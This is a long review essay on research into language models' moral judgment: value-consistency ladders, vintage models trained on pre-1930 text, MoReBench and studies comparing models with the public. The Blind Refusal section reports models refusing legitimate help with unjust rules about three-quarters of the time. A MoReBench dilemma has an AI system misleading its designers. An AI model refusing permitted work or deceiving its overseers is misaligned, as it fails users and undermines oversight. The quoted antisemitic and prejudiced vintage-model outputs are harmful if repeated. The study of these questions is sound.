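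People's ability to rate arguments also seems limited. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare pairs of answers to moral problems on five points, including which answer identified the important features of the case and which better explained why they mattered. The points did not include whether the rater agreed with the verdict. On average, 72% of raters chose the more popular answer. With about a dozen raters per comparison, random choices would give a little over 60%. The raters therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but they may have been responding partly to style. Lazar, a co-author of the study, writes in his Cosmos Institute essay that irrelevant features such as an answer's length often sway such judgments.

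Even perfect ratings of argument would leave some questions open. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson published a very careful defence of abortion, and in 1989, Don Marquis published a very careful argument that abortion is almost always seriously wrong. A model that selected for quality of argument would draw on both, giving the user a better debate than the internet usually offers but no verdict. Selecting for quality helps more when the careful authors are mostly on one side. This may well be true of many moral blind spots, because people seldom write a careful defence of something that nobody around them questions. If so, a practice could also look indefensible merely because its supporters haven't yet had to defend it.

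### From shared premises to an unpopular conclusion

The remaining candidate is consistency, which doesn't depend on recognising wise people. A model could start from what nearly everybody accepts and reason consistently to a conclusion that few people accept.

The philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) is the standard example. Singer argues that pain matters equally whoever feels it. We don't think a baby's pain matters less because the baby can't reason or speak, so we can't use those grounds to dismiss the pain of an animal. A simplified version of the argument, applied to the hens, has three premises:

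1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit.
2. Hens in small cages suffer greatly.
3. Slightly cheaper eggs are a small benefit.

These three premises imply that keeping hens in small cages for cheaper eggs is wrong. Suppose that 95 authors in 100 accept each premise. At most 15 can reject any of them, so at least 85 accept all three. If 70 authors also approve of the cages, at least 55 contradict themselves. A model that detected the contradiction and resolved it in favour of the premises would reach a better-supported conclusion than most of the authors it learned from, using only beliefs they hold.

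The argument depends a lot on how widely people share the premises. If only 75 authors in 100 accept each of the three premises, every author who approves of the cages might reject one of them, with different authors rejecting different premises, and then no author is inconsistent. A model that gives the majority view on each statement would still give all three premises as true and the cages as acceptable. Pooling can therefore create a contradiction that no single author holds. Resolving it in favour of the premises then isn't an insight drawn from what people believe, because most people never believed all three premises together.

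The main objection is that one can resolve a contradiction by giving up a premise instead, for example by limiting the rule against causing suffering to human beings. In a published debate with Singer in 2001, the American judge Richard Posner said roughly that if he had to choose between philosophy and the intuition that belonging to our species matters, he would give up philosophy. That position is consistent. Consistent reasoning can also lead to conclusions that few people like. Singer himself concluded that killing a newborn baby is not equivalent to killing an older person who wants to go on living, and many readers have taken this as evidence that something is wrong with his premises.

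Checking for consistency can show that a set of beliefs can't all be true, but not which one is false. To choose between them, a judge has to look at what else each belief supports. Almost everyone relies on the rule about great suffering and small benefits, for example when thinking about bullying, cruelty to dogs or surgery without anaesthetic. Dropping it would mean revising many other judgments, whereas dropping the approval of cages would mean revising very few. Restricting the rule to humans would require fewer revisions than dropping it, but it wouldn't explain why cruelty to dogs is wrong. This favours Singer's view on cages but doesn't prove it. Lazar's idea of coherence is similar, and he takes it from Rawls, who thought that we should adjust principles and particular judgments to one another until they fit.

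Alizadeh and colleagues tested something like a mechanical version of this by searching for labels that are consistent and easy to predict from one another. In one experiment, they used a test that Delphi's designers had built by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. Denying a right to any group counts as an error. Base models were wrong on about 12% of the statements and post-trained chat models on about 10%, while the self-consistent labels were wrong on 4%.

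This is encouraging, because a model that grants a right to most groups but not to poor people has learned a prejudice from its text, and enforcing consistency removed much of that prejudice without human correction. But modern writers overwhelmingly endorse equal rights in principle, so the method was moving the model towards the majority's stated view. The method also brought the smallest gains on religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, it appears to work only for concepts that already stand out in the base model. If public opinion on a question stands out more than any argument against it, the labels that best predict one another might be the public's.

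### A hundred ladders

Researchers can directly measure whether a model's values are consistent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements about the state of the world and built a "ladder" for each, with seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about debt, for instance, could run from crushing debt to a trivial amount. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the versions, then revised some by hand and used GPT-5.5 to check that the order was clear. This left 100 ladders.

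They then compared every version on each ladder with the same 30 other statements, asking models which state of the world they would prefer. If a model prefers a small debt to some other misfortune, it should also prefer a trivial debt to that misfortune. So with each step up the ladder, the model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often. Each ladder paired with one comparison statement gives a curve of seven points, which makes 3,000 curves for each model. The main score is the share of curves that never fall, so even one small dip makes a curve fail.

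| Model | Curves that never fall | Fit to a steady trend (1 is perfect) | Curves with a statistically reliable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, base model | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5, post-trained, without reasoning | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% |

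The base model, which has learned only to predict text, scored by far the lowest on the main measure, while the 15 post-trained configurations scored between 25.3% and 80.1%. Lazar's explanation is that a base model is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and post-training brings out one of them. This agrees with the theoretical point that a model that samples each verdict separately from a mixture of authors will be less consistent than any one of them.

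The base model does much better in the other columns. Its preferences followed a steady trend about as closely as those of any model in the study, and 87.4% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the second-highest share. Seven different values in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so even 10.1% is far above chance.

Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers measured the models. They scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, which can dip slightly from one rung to the next. The other models gave actual answers at temperature 0, and Ajayi and colleagues report that their win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. A model that picks the same option on every rung produces a flat line, which passes the test. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves and the smallest share of curves with a reliable trend, so its high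 score reflects firm preferences as well as consistent ones.

Consistency was lowest on religion and personal freedom and highest on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training text, which are greater where people disagree more. If so, a model's judgments would be least consistent on the subjects where someone might want to use consistency to get beyond common opinion. But 66 of the study's 100 ladders concern politics, personal finances or the economy, and only one concerns religion, three personal freedom and four life and species, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

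A high score would not show good moral judgment, since a Victorian who always preferred more authority for husbands to less would produce perfect curves on a ladder about marriage. Consistency is still a useful marker because most moral errors eventually conflict with something else the person believes, and a model has to detect a conflict before it can resolve it. The experiment suggests that current models detect some conflicts and miss many others. Reasoning in writing before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered the score of the post-trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

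### What "better" would mean

Moral realists think that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone believes. For them, a better view is one that is closer to those facts, all four markers are only evidence, and the majority can be wrong about any moral question. Lazar asks whether we would learn something about the basis of morality if models trained in different ways arrived at similar moral concepts. Such agreement would be weak evidence that the models had found the same moral facts, because most models learn from overlapping text and would probably resemble one another whether or not there were any facts to find.

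If relativism is true, and a society's norms decide what is right in it, a model can improve on typical opinion mainly by applying those norms more carefully than most people do. For example, it could point out that a practice conflicts with standards the society already accepts. But if a model in 1870 had rejected a husband's authority over his wife when every relevant norm supported it, the model would have been wrong about the morality of 1870, even if we admire its answer now.

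Constructivists hold that moral truths are the principles people would agree on under suitable conditions, for instance if everyone were informed, impartial and reasoning well. On this theory, good argument and consistency are part of what makes a view right, not just evidence that it is. This is the most favourable theory for a predictive model, because imagining how people would reason under better conditions is close to the extrapolation that Sutskever described. Rawls, the best-known constructivist, didn't expect such reasoning to settle every dispute.

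Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. They can still call one outlook better than another, which expresses a preference for, say, being well informed and even-handed. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false, so they can only compare outlooks on other grounds, such as whether the outlooks rest on true beliefs about the world. On either theory, a model could still express an outlook that is better than Cartwright's in one of these senses.

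Lazar's group tries to avoid choosing between the theories by asking whether a model's judgments are reasonable, meaning well reasoned and within the range that society finds acceptable. This is a sensible standard for a product that millions of people with different beliefs will use, but a poor one for detecting moral insight, because the range of acceptable opinion contains the blind spots of its time. Benjamin Lay's condemnation of slavery, for example, would have fallen outside that range in 1738.

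## What models trained only on old text say about right and wrong

People writing today know how the debate over slavery ended, but researchers can keep that hindsight out of a model by training it only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these vintage models in *Introducing talkie* and credit the term to the researcher Owain Evans. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments*, the instruction doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from later text.

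If a model trained only on old text repeats the prejudices of its period, that is weak evidence for any of the three positions. Such a model should hold the old views if prediction limits it to the views in its training text, but people who reject that limit also expect this by default. Suppose that one in ten of the passages about some practice printed before 1913 condemned it. On all three positions, a perfect predictor given a neutral question would condemn the practice 10% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at temperatures near 0.

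The positions differ on what happens when the context changes. On the typical-opinion view, a prompt can switch the model from one common outlook to another but can't make its judgments better than typical ones. People who think that models learn to represent the best authors expect a few pages in a careful writer's style to raise the 10% considerably, even if those pages never mention the practice. Sutskever's stronger version implies that a good enough model could reach conclusions that nobody in its training text had written down. On the pooling view, the model's most common answers should be better than those of most writers in its training text where they made different mistakes, but should repeat the mistakes that most of them shared.

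### Four families of vintage model

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Last year of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |

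Levine and colleagues trained talkie on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright on works up to then has expired. They also trained a modern twin on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the page where the team publishes its models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Any difference between talkie and its twin must come mostly from the text, whereas a difference between talkie and a commercial chatbot could also come from size or later training.

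Very few of these models' answers to moral questions have been published. The talkie announcement contains none, only a warning that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend people. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, say that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", but the answers they publish concern historical events and the meanings of words such as "coach". They also mention Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, but give none of its moral answers.

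There is more evidence about the Polish models, and it concerns antisemitism. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gave two of them the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia" (Galicia was then a province of Austria-Hungary). The 107-million-parameter model continued with a hostile passage describing a Jewish tavern-keeper as a promoter of drunkenness who was unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the style of a population survey and made up the figures. It wrote that the province had 700,000 foreign Jews and, a few lines later, that it had once had 82,000 Jews in total.

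Much of the period's writing on the subject of that prompt was hostile, so the result shows that the models can produce antisemitic text but not how often they do. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. Kocur then collected 2,577 continuations of passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 320 of the continuations (12.4%) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of those 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. When five modern language models judged an earlier set of flagged passages, the share they rated as prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%.

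Most newspaper paragraphs express no moral opinion about anybody, so a rate of 1% doesn't mean that the writers were tolerant. A vintage model may therefore show its prejudices only when a prompt raises the subject, and the same could be true of its better opinions.

### An experiment on spelling

Kocur also tested whether a vintage model reproduces competing usages in the same proportions as its corpus, and whether context changes the model's proportions. The test used spelling, which has no moral content but is easy to count. Polish printers of the period spelled the word for "commission" either "komisya" or "komisja", depending largely on the periodical. In Lwów, one newspaper used the newer "-ja" form in 5% of cases and another in 98%.

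In text that Kocur had kept out of training, the newer spelling made up 33% of cases. The 349-million-parameter model used it in 27%, a difference well within the margin of error. When Kocur put four old newspaper passages, all in the older spelling, in front of the prompts, the model's use of the newer spelling fell to 3%. The model had learned both spellings in roughly their true proportions, as in the example of 100 passages about hens, where a good predictor keeps the minority's share. It also picked up from the context which kind of writer it was continuing.

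Kocur ran the same test on two modern Polish base models. A heading announcing an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper, in the old spelling, changed their spelling by about one percentage point or less, and they still used the newer form more than 95% of the time. The four passages lowered use of the newer form to 45% in one model and 77% in the other. So showing a base model the kind of writing wanted can work far better than describing it. A moral outlook is much harder to pick up than a spelling, so the result only suggests how to look for one.

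### Twelve moral questions for talkie

*Time Machine Experiments* includes moral verdicts from talkie. The researchers wanted to know whether encountering a model from 1930 would change people's belief that morals have declined, and they needed questions to which the model would give definite answers. They began with about 420 wordings, most from Gallup polls that first ran between the mid-1930s and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972.

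They kept a question only if people in 1930 and today would both understand it, if it asked for a moral evaluation instead of a fact or a forecast, and if they could phrase it without moral vocabulary. Forty-one questions survived, and they chose 12. These concern:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- same-sex relations, and employing an openly homosexual teacher
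- marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty and euthanasia
- hitting children who misbehave
- police permits for buying a gun

None of the 12 concerns Jews or empire.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". They had talkie complete it with a one-word judgment, then added that word to the sentence and asked for a reason of at most 12 words. They did this 25 times per question at temperature 1. Then they read the answers, discarded the incoherent and circular ones, and picked one as the model's verdict, favoring the side it had taken most often.

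The paper prints three of the 12 verdicts. For talkie, the death penalty for murder was "justifiable", because "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". Hitting a child was also "justifiable", because "it prevents him from doing worse". A marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". GPT-5.5, which the researchers used for comparison, took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the 12 questions. (In 94 of its first 300 answers, GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side, so the researchers made it choose one.)

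There is little evidence that these views were typical of 1930, although they look like what one would expect from that time. No opinion polls on these subjects exist from before the model's cutoff, so the researchers compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest polls available. Talkie agreed with the public on five of the eight Gallup questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. Some of the polls are decades later than the text, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in public opinion.

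The choice of questions probably exaggerates how far talkie's moral views are from present-day ones. The researchers picked the four General Social Survey questions from a list that favoured subjects on which opinion had changed most, and they describe the 12 as a sample of contested positions. Including questions about theft and perjury would have produced more agreement.

How the 25 answers divided is the most useful information here. On euthanasia and hitting children, talkie's answers fell on both sides, as we would expect from a mixture of authors who disagreed. The paper records only one verdict for each of the other ten questions. Even with a full record, 25 answers would be too few to reliably find a rare opinion. If one answer in 20 dissented, a set of 25 would contain no dissent about 28% of the time.

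The researchers recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and assigned each to talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, then predicted its verdicts and reasons on four of the 12 questions, with up to three attempts at each and feedback after every attempt. An automated judge scored the predictions from 0 to 5, giving at least 3 to any that correctly identified the side the model took.

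On their best attempts, participants scored an average of 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. People today can evidently guess the moral opinions of a model trained on text up to 1930 almost as well as those of a current one, as we would expect if talkie gives its period's stock views. However, the researchers favored reasons that participants could plausibly guess, which partly explains the high scores.

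Meeting talkie lowered participants' opinion of people in the past. At the start, both groups rated people of 100 years ago at about 5.5 out of 7 for how much they valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The rating fell to 4.66 in the group that met talkie and to 5.39 in the group that met GPT-5.5. Both groups had initially rated people today lower than people 100 years ago. That gap disappeared in the talkie group and hardly changed in the other. These ratings measure what participants thought of people in 1930, but don't show whether talkie's judgments were better or worse than those of the people who wrote its training text.

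In the free conversations, participants often noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that contradicted it. The same contradiction would appear in a corpus where nearly everyone praised equality and most people made exceptions. A model that dropped the exceptions would have improved on the people who wrote its training text simply by being consistent, but talkie didn't drop them by default.

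### Modern text in old corpora

Keeping later text out of these models' training data is difficult. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The current version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They identified the journal of the US House of Representatives as the likely source. Their filter had let in recent volumes because the catalogue dated them to 1789, the year the series began.

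The leaks of modern text are small by most measures. When Luo and colleagues asked about events from after each model's cutoff, none of the vintage models showed any knowledge of more than 0.9% of them. But even a small leak could distort a test of a model's moral views. Suppose that 100,000 old passages discuss some practice and only 10 condemn it. If 0.1% of the passages are modern, which is within Kocur's estimated range of 0.04% to 0.38% for the Polish corpus, there are 100 modern passages. If 90 of those condemn the practice, nine in ten of the condemnations in the corpus are modern, and a model that seemed unexpectedly enlightened would mostly be reflecting modern text.

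Levine and colleagues also mention modern introductions and footnotes in editions of old books. These are especially bad for a moral test because an editor's introduction to an abolitionist pamphlet reveals which side turned out to be right. Luo and colleagues add that leaked moral values are harder to detect than leaked facts, since someone has to elicit particular answers from the model and judge them.

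### Modern judges, small models and educated authors

Post-training also introduces modern influence. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well it followed instructions, though not its ethics, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The team accepts that this process made talkie more modern, and an earlier version answered in bulleted lists afterwards. The etiquette manuals may have the opposite effect, moving its answers towards what respectable people of the time approved of.

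*Time Machine Experiments* describes the talkie model it used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is unclear how much this training influenced the model's verdicts on race and children. Luo and colleagues controlled TypewriterLM's training more strictly by limiting its training answers to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". However, modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the answers. Testing the base models would avoid the influence of instruction tuning.

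Vintage models are also weak for their size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, talkie scored 49.8%, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%. Bad scans are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A vintage model may therefore fail to produce a careful argument against a prejudice because it can't produce careful arguments on any subject.

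Some of the weakness comes from the wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Modern wording probably also makes vintage models' moral reasoning look worse than it is.

*Time Machine Experiments* warns that surviving print over-represents people who were literate and had connections to institutions. Most of the authors were men. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and a single library in Kraków supplied about four-fifths of the Polish corpus. Transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence, make up 0.07% of TypewriterLM's text. The typical view in the corpus is therefore that of educated men, which was probably better than average on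 some questions, such as witchcraft, and worse on others, such as whether wives should control their own property.

### The dissenters in the library

The old corpora also contain writers whose moral views were ahead of their time. In 1754, the Quaker John Woolman published an essay against keeping slaves. In a book published in 1789, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?" The books from Harvard almost certainly include both. TypewriterLM's corpus also contains Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, which covers Mill's 1867 speech proposing to give women the vote.

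None of the four projects reports trying to make a vintage model write like one of these dissenters on a new subject. It might work, since in Kocur's spelling test four short passages, less than a page in all, shifted a small base model almost entirely to imitating one kind of writer. But newspapers that preferred the older spelling were common, whereas Bentham's remark is in a footnote in a long book about law. Later campaigners quoted it, which helps, but a model may still have learned it as a famous phrase without learning to reason from it.

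Slavery is a poor subject for such a test, because the abolitionists had won long before 1913 and later Victorian writers honoured them. A test on slavery would need a model trained on nothing written after about 1770, and most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900. Better subjects are questions that were still unsettled at the cutoff, or that hardly anybody had raised. For a model whose training text ends in 1913, these include a husband's legal immunity for raping his wife, laws against sex between men, and racial segregation.

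### A test that could decide

A decisive test would compare a base model at least as large as talkie, with a cutoff of 1913, with a matching model trained on modern text. The researchers would write about 40 moral questions in period prose, on subjects that people have since largely settled. Before testing the model, they would read a random sample of the corpus on each subject and count the dissenting passages. Some questions should concern reforms that educated people of the time favoured and later generations rejected, such as compulsory sterilisation, because otherwise a model that simply sided with reformers would seem to have good moral judgment.

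Each question would follow one of four contexts of equal length, none of which mentions its subject:

1. ordinary newspaper columns
2. the same columns under a heading announcing an unusually wise author
3. pages that readers had picked for the quality of their argument, without knowing the writers' other opinions
4. pages by known dissenters about something else, such as Bentham on prisons

The researchers would collect 200 answers per question in each context at temperature 1, count the verdicts, and have readers who didn't know the context grade the arguments. A rise in dissent from 5% to 15% would then be more than three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. They would also grade several prolific authors from the corpus on the same questions, to test the pooling view's claim about beating them.

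Another control would help test Sutskever's claim. *Time Machine Experiments* proposes training two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training text mentions the Second World War. Researchers could do the same with a moral argument by training one model on all the text and a second on the same text without any passage that objects to a husband's authority over his wife. If the second model still produced the objection, it would have worked it out from the remaining text.

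| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Dissent stays near its share of the corpus in all four contexts, or rises only where the dissent was already common | Prediction yields typical opinion |
| Dissent rises sharply after the well-argued pages, and support for sterilisation doesn't rise with it | The model has learned to represent better authors |
| The model trained without the objection produces it anyway | The model can go beyond every author |
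| The most common verdicts after ordinary columns beat the best individual author, and most failures are errors that the authors shared | Pooling beats the judges |

More than one of these could be true, since the model might pool views well by default and also respond to well-argued pages. Support for sterilisation might also rise along with dissent about marriage, which would suggest that the model had learned what educated reformers of 1913 thought but not which of their reforms were justified.

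Most of the test needs no new training, because the base version of talkie and its twin are already public and a 1930 cutoff is early enough for many of the questions. Removing the dissenters' writing from the training data would require training a model from scratch. A small one would be cheap, since Kocur trained all three Polish models on one rented graphics card for about $104. But a model that small is unlikely to follow an argument about marriage. In one story by the largest of the Polish models, a servant enters a room and then knocks on the door.

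## How today's models compare with ordinary people and with ethicists

Until someone runs that test on vintage models, most of the evidence about models' moral judgment comes from the assistants people use now. Developers have post-trained all of these assistants, so their results don't directly show the effect of next-token prediction alone. The studies also use different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

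### Advice that readers prefer

In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published a modified Turing test in which American adults rated moral judgments written by people and by GPT-4, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy they seemed. Once they knew that a computer had written some of the passages, they identified those more often than chance.

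Danica Dillion, who led the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5's ratings with people's, and her colleagues reported two harder tests in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). In the first, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations above those of a representative sample of Americans. In the second, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers letters.

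Both studies measured what members of the public thought of the answers, and the models did very well on that measure. Readers can spot some real faults, such as advice that overlooks somebody mentioned in the letter, but they share their society's blind spots. Most newspaper readers in 1870 would probably have preferred a columnist who told an unhappy wife to be patient to one who argued, as Mill did, for women's equality.

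OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to give answers that people rate highly, so high scores on a test that uses human ratings are not very surprising. The scores show that people like the advice, which matters if the question is whether people will take it.

### A marking scheme written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 dilemmas, using marking schemes written by 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates. Each scheme lists at least 20 things that a good analysis should do or avoid, weighted from −3 to +3. In one dilemma, an AI system could help more people in crisis by misleading its designers. One criterion, worth +3, was that the answer should consider the system's obligations to the patients who would rely on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed this point because it reasoned mostly about the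 designers.

A response that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one scores 100. The criteria assess the reasoning and don't require a particular verdict. A language model marks the responses, and its marks agreed with an expert's about as closely as a second expert's did.

The best models' step-by-step reasoning scored between about 60 and 70, and the average over 14 models was 55. Their final answers scored between 63 and 78. In those answers, the models were best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing competing considerations. Scores had little to do with how well a model did at mathematics or programming.

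The philosophers' writing scored below 70. To check the marking schemes, 11 experts wrote analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, about 500 words each. The best analyses from one group of experts averaged 53, and those from another group, which argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 55.

This comparison is small and somewhat unfair to the philosophers, who had to defend a conclusion that the researchers assigned and who wrote less. The models' final answers averaged about 4,900 characters, compared with roughly 3,000 for a 500-word answer, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The philosophers scored about 18 points per thousand characters and the models about 16, so much of the models' advantage seems to come from writing more.

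*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, argues that the benchmark still understates models' moral knowledge. An open-ended answer has to leave out some considerations, whereas the philosophers were asked to list everything that mattered. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and used a language model to check how much of the philosophers' schemes these covered.

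| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the experts' criteria in its marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The small models did about as well as the large ones. Zhu and Lazar think this suggests that even small models have enough moral knowledge and that the difficulty lies in organising it into an answer. But it could also mean that the task is easy. Nearly every dilemma has people who might get hurt, someone who might lose trust and a rule someone might break, so a fairly generic list could cover much of any expert's scheme. Scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the experts' scheme for a different one would help test this.

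Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that were too narrow by the benchmark's own rules, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria seem to have been unfair because they bundled several demands together. But two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, so most of the new criteria do little to separate good moral reasoning from mediocre.

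Zhu and Lazar required each criterion to reflect what most good responses would include. This is a reasonable way to mark fairly, but it means the marking scheme records what competent philosophers agree on. As with Delphi's test, a model gets no credit for a point its markers missed.

Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria that models and experts listed for 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts seemed likeliest to have unique points about them. The models still listed 5,748 criteria that the experts didn't, while the experts listed 2,542 that the models didn't. Most of the difference is advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to its conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count this as moral content. The experts had slightly more unique criteria about consequences, harms and benefits. But the models raised respect for dignity 50 times and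 humiliation or shame 47 times, while the experts raised each four times. The experts may have missed these points or thought them unimportant.

### Rules that don't deserve obedience

These studies look at what models write when somebody asks for an analysis. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) looks at what models do when somebody asks for help breaking a bad rule. A tenant might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a journalist to get round an authoritarian government's censorship.

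Gemini 3 Pro wrote the study's 1,290 cases, which include a control group with just rules. In the others, the rule comes from a body with no right to impose it, is unjust or pointless in itself, is sound but unfairly applied, or is valid but the person has a compelling reason to break it. The researchers dropped any case in which a reasonable person wouldn't immediately see that something was wrong.

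Researchers put the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about just ones. In the other 75.4% of bad-rule cases, they declined or offered sympathy and alternatives that didn't let the person do what they had asked. Even excluding requests for information that could be dangerous in other hands, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time.

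The models differed widely. Configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with 8% to 11% of the requests to break bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests to break just rules, so it was mainly more permissive overall. Later models may behave differently, since companies can change how readily their models refuse.

In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but they often still refused. This figure may be too high, because human reviewers found that the automated judge too readily gave models credit for this discussion.

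The study measures models against something close to common opinion, since almost anybody would see the injustice in its cases. The models did badly by that standard. But a person can agree that a rule is unjust without agreeing that a company's product should help people break it. The study has no human comparison, and a helpline employee might also sympathise but decline to help.

These refusals are poor evidence that prediction limits moral judgment. The text that models learn from contains plenty of advice on getting around bad rules, and Pattison and colleagues' categories were inspired by Reddit requests for such advice. The more likely cause is post-training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. If so, post-training made the models behave worse than the common opinion they had learned would recommend.

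### Further from the public

Kirgis compared 21 models directly with the public, using 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated in a survey published in 2015. In each, someone breaks one kind of moral norm, such as a student who copies a classmate's answers or an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each one from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong".

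On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the public did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest on loyalty. For almost all the companies, the larger and newer models differed from the public in the same direction as the smaller and older ones, but by more.

The distance between a model's moral ratings and the public's doesn't show which side is right. A model would have to disagree with the public about something whether its moral judgment was better or worse than theirs. If people give the joking employee a 2, a model that gives him a 1 is as far from them as a model that gives him a 3. A model that answered partly at random would also differ from the public, but Kirgis's models mostly differed in the same direction, so randomness can't be the main explanation.

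The movement is towards the priorities of American liberals, and people with more education write more of what appears online, so more capable models may simply be reproducing the typical views of a different group. Kirgis could test this with his data by comparing the models with liberal respondents and with highly educated respondents separately. If the models were close to either group, they would have moved from one group's typical views to another's.

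*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examines the reasons behind a verdict. People in two samples, of 125 and 742, had read about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper, and had rated the doctor's character and possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models.

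The table shows how much the average ratings rose or fell when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample, whose participants read the story as if it had just happened in their own team.

| | Moral character | Wanting to help others | Wanting to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
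| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

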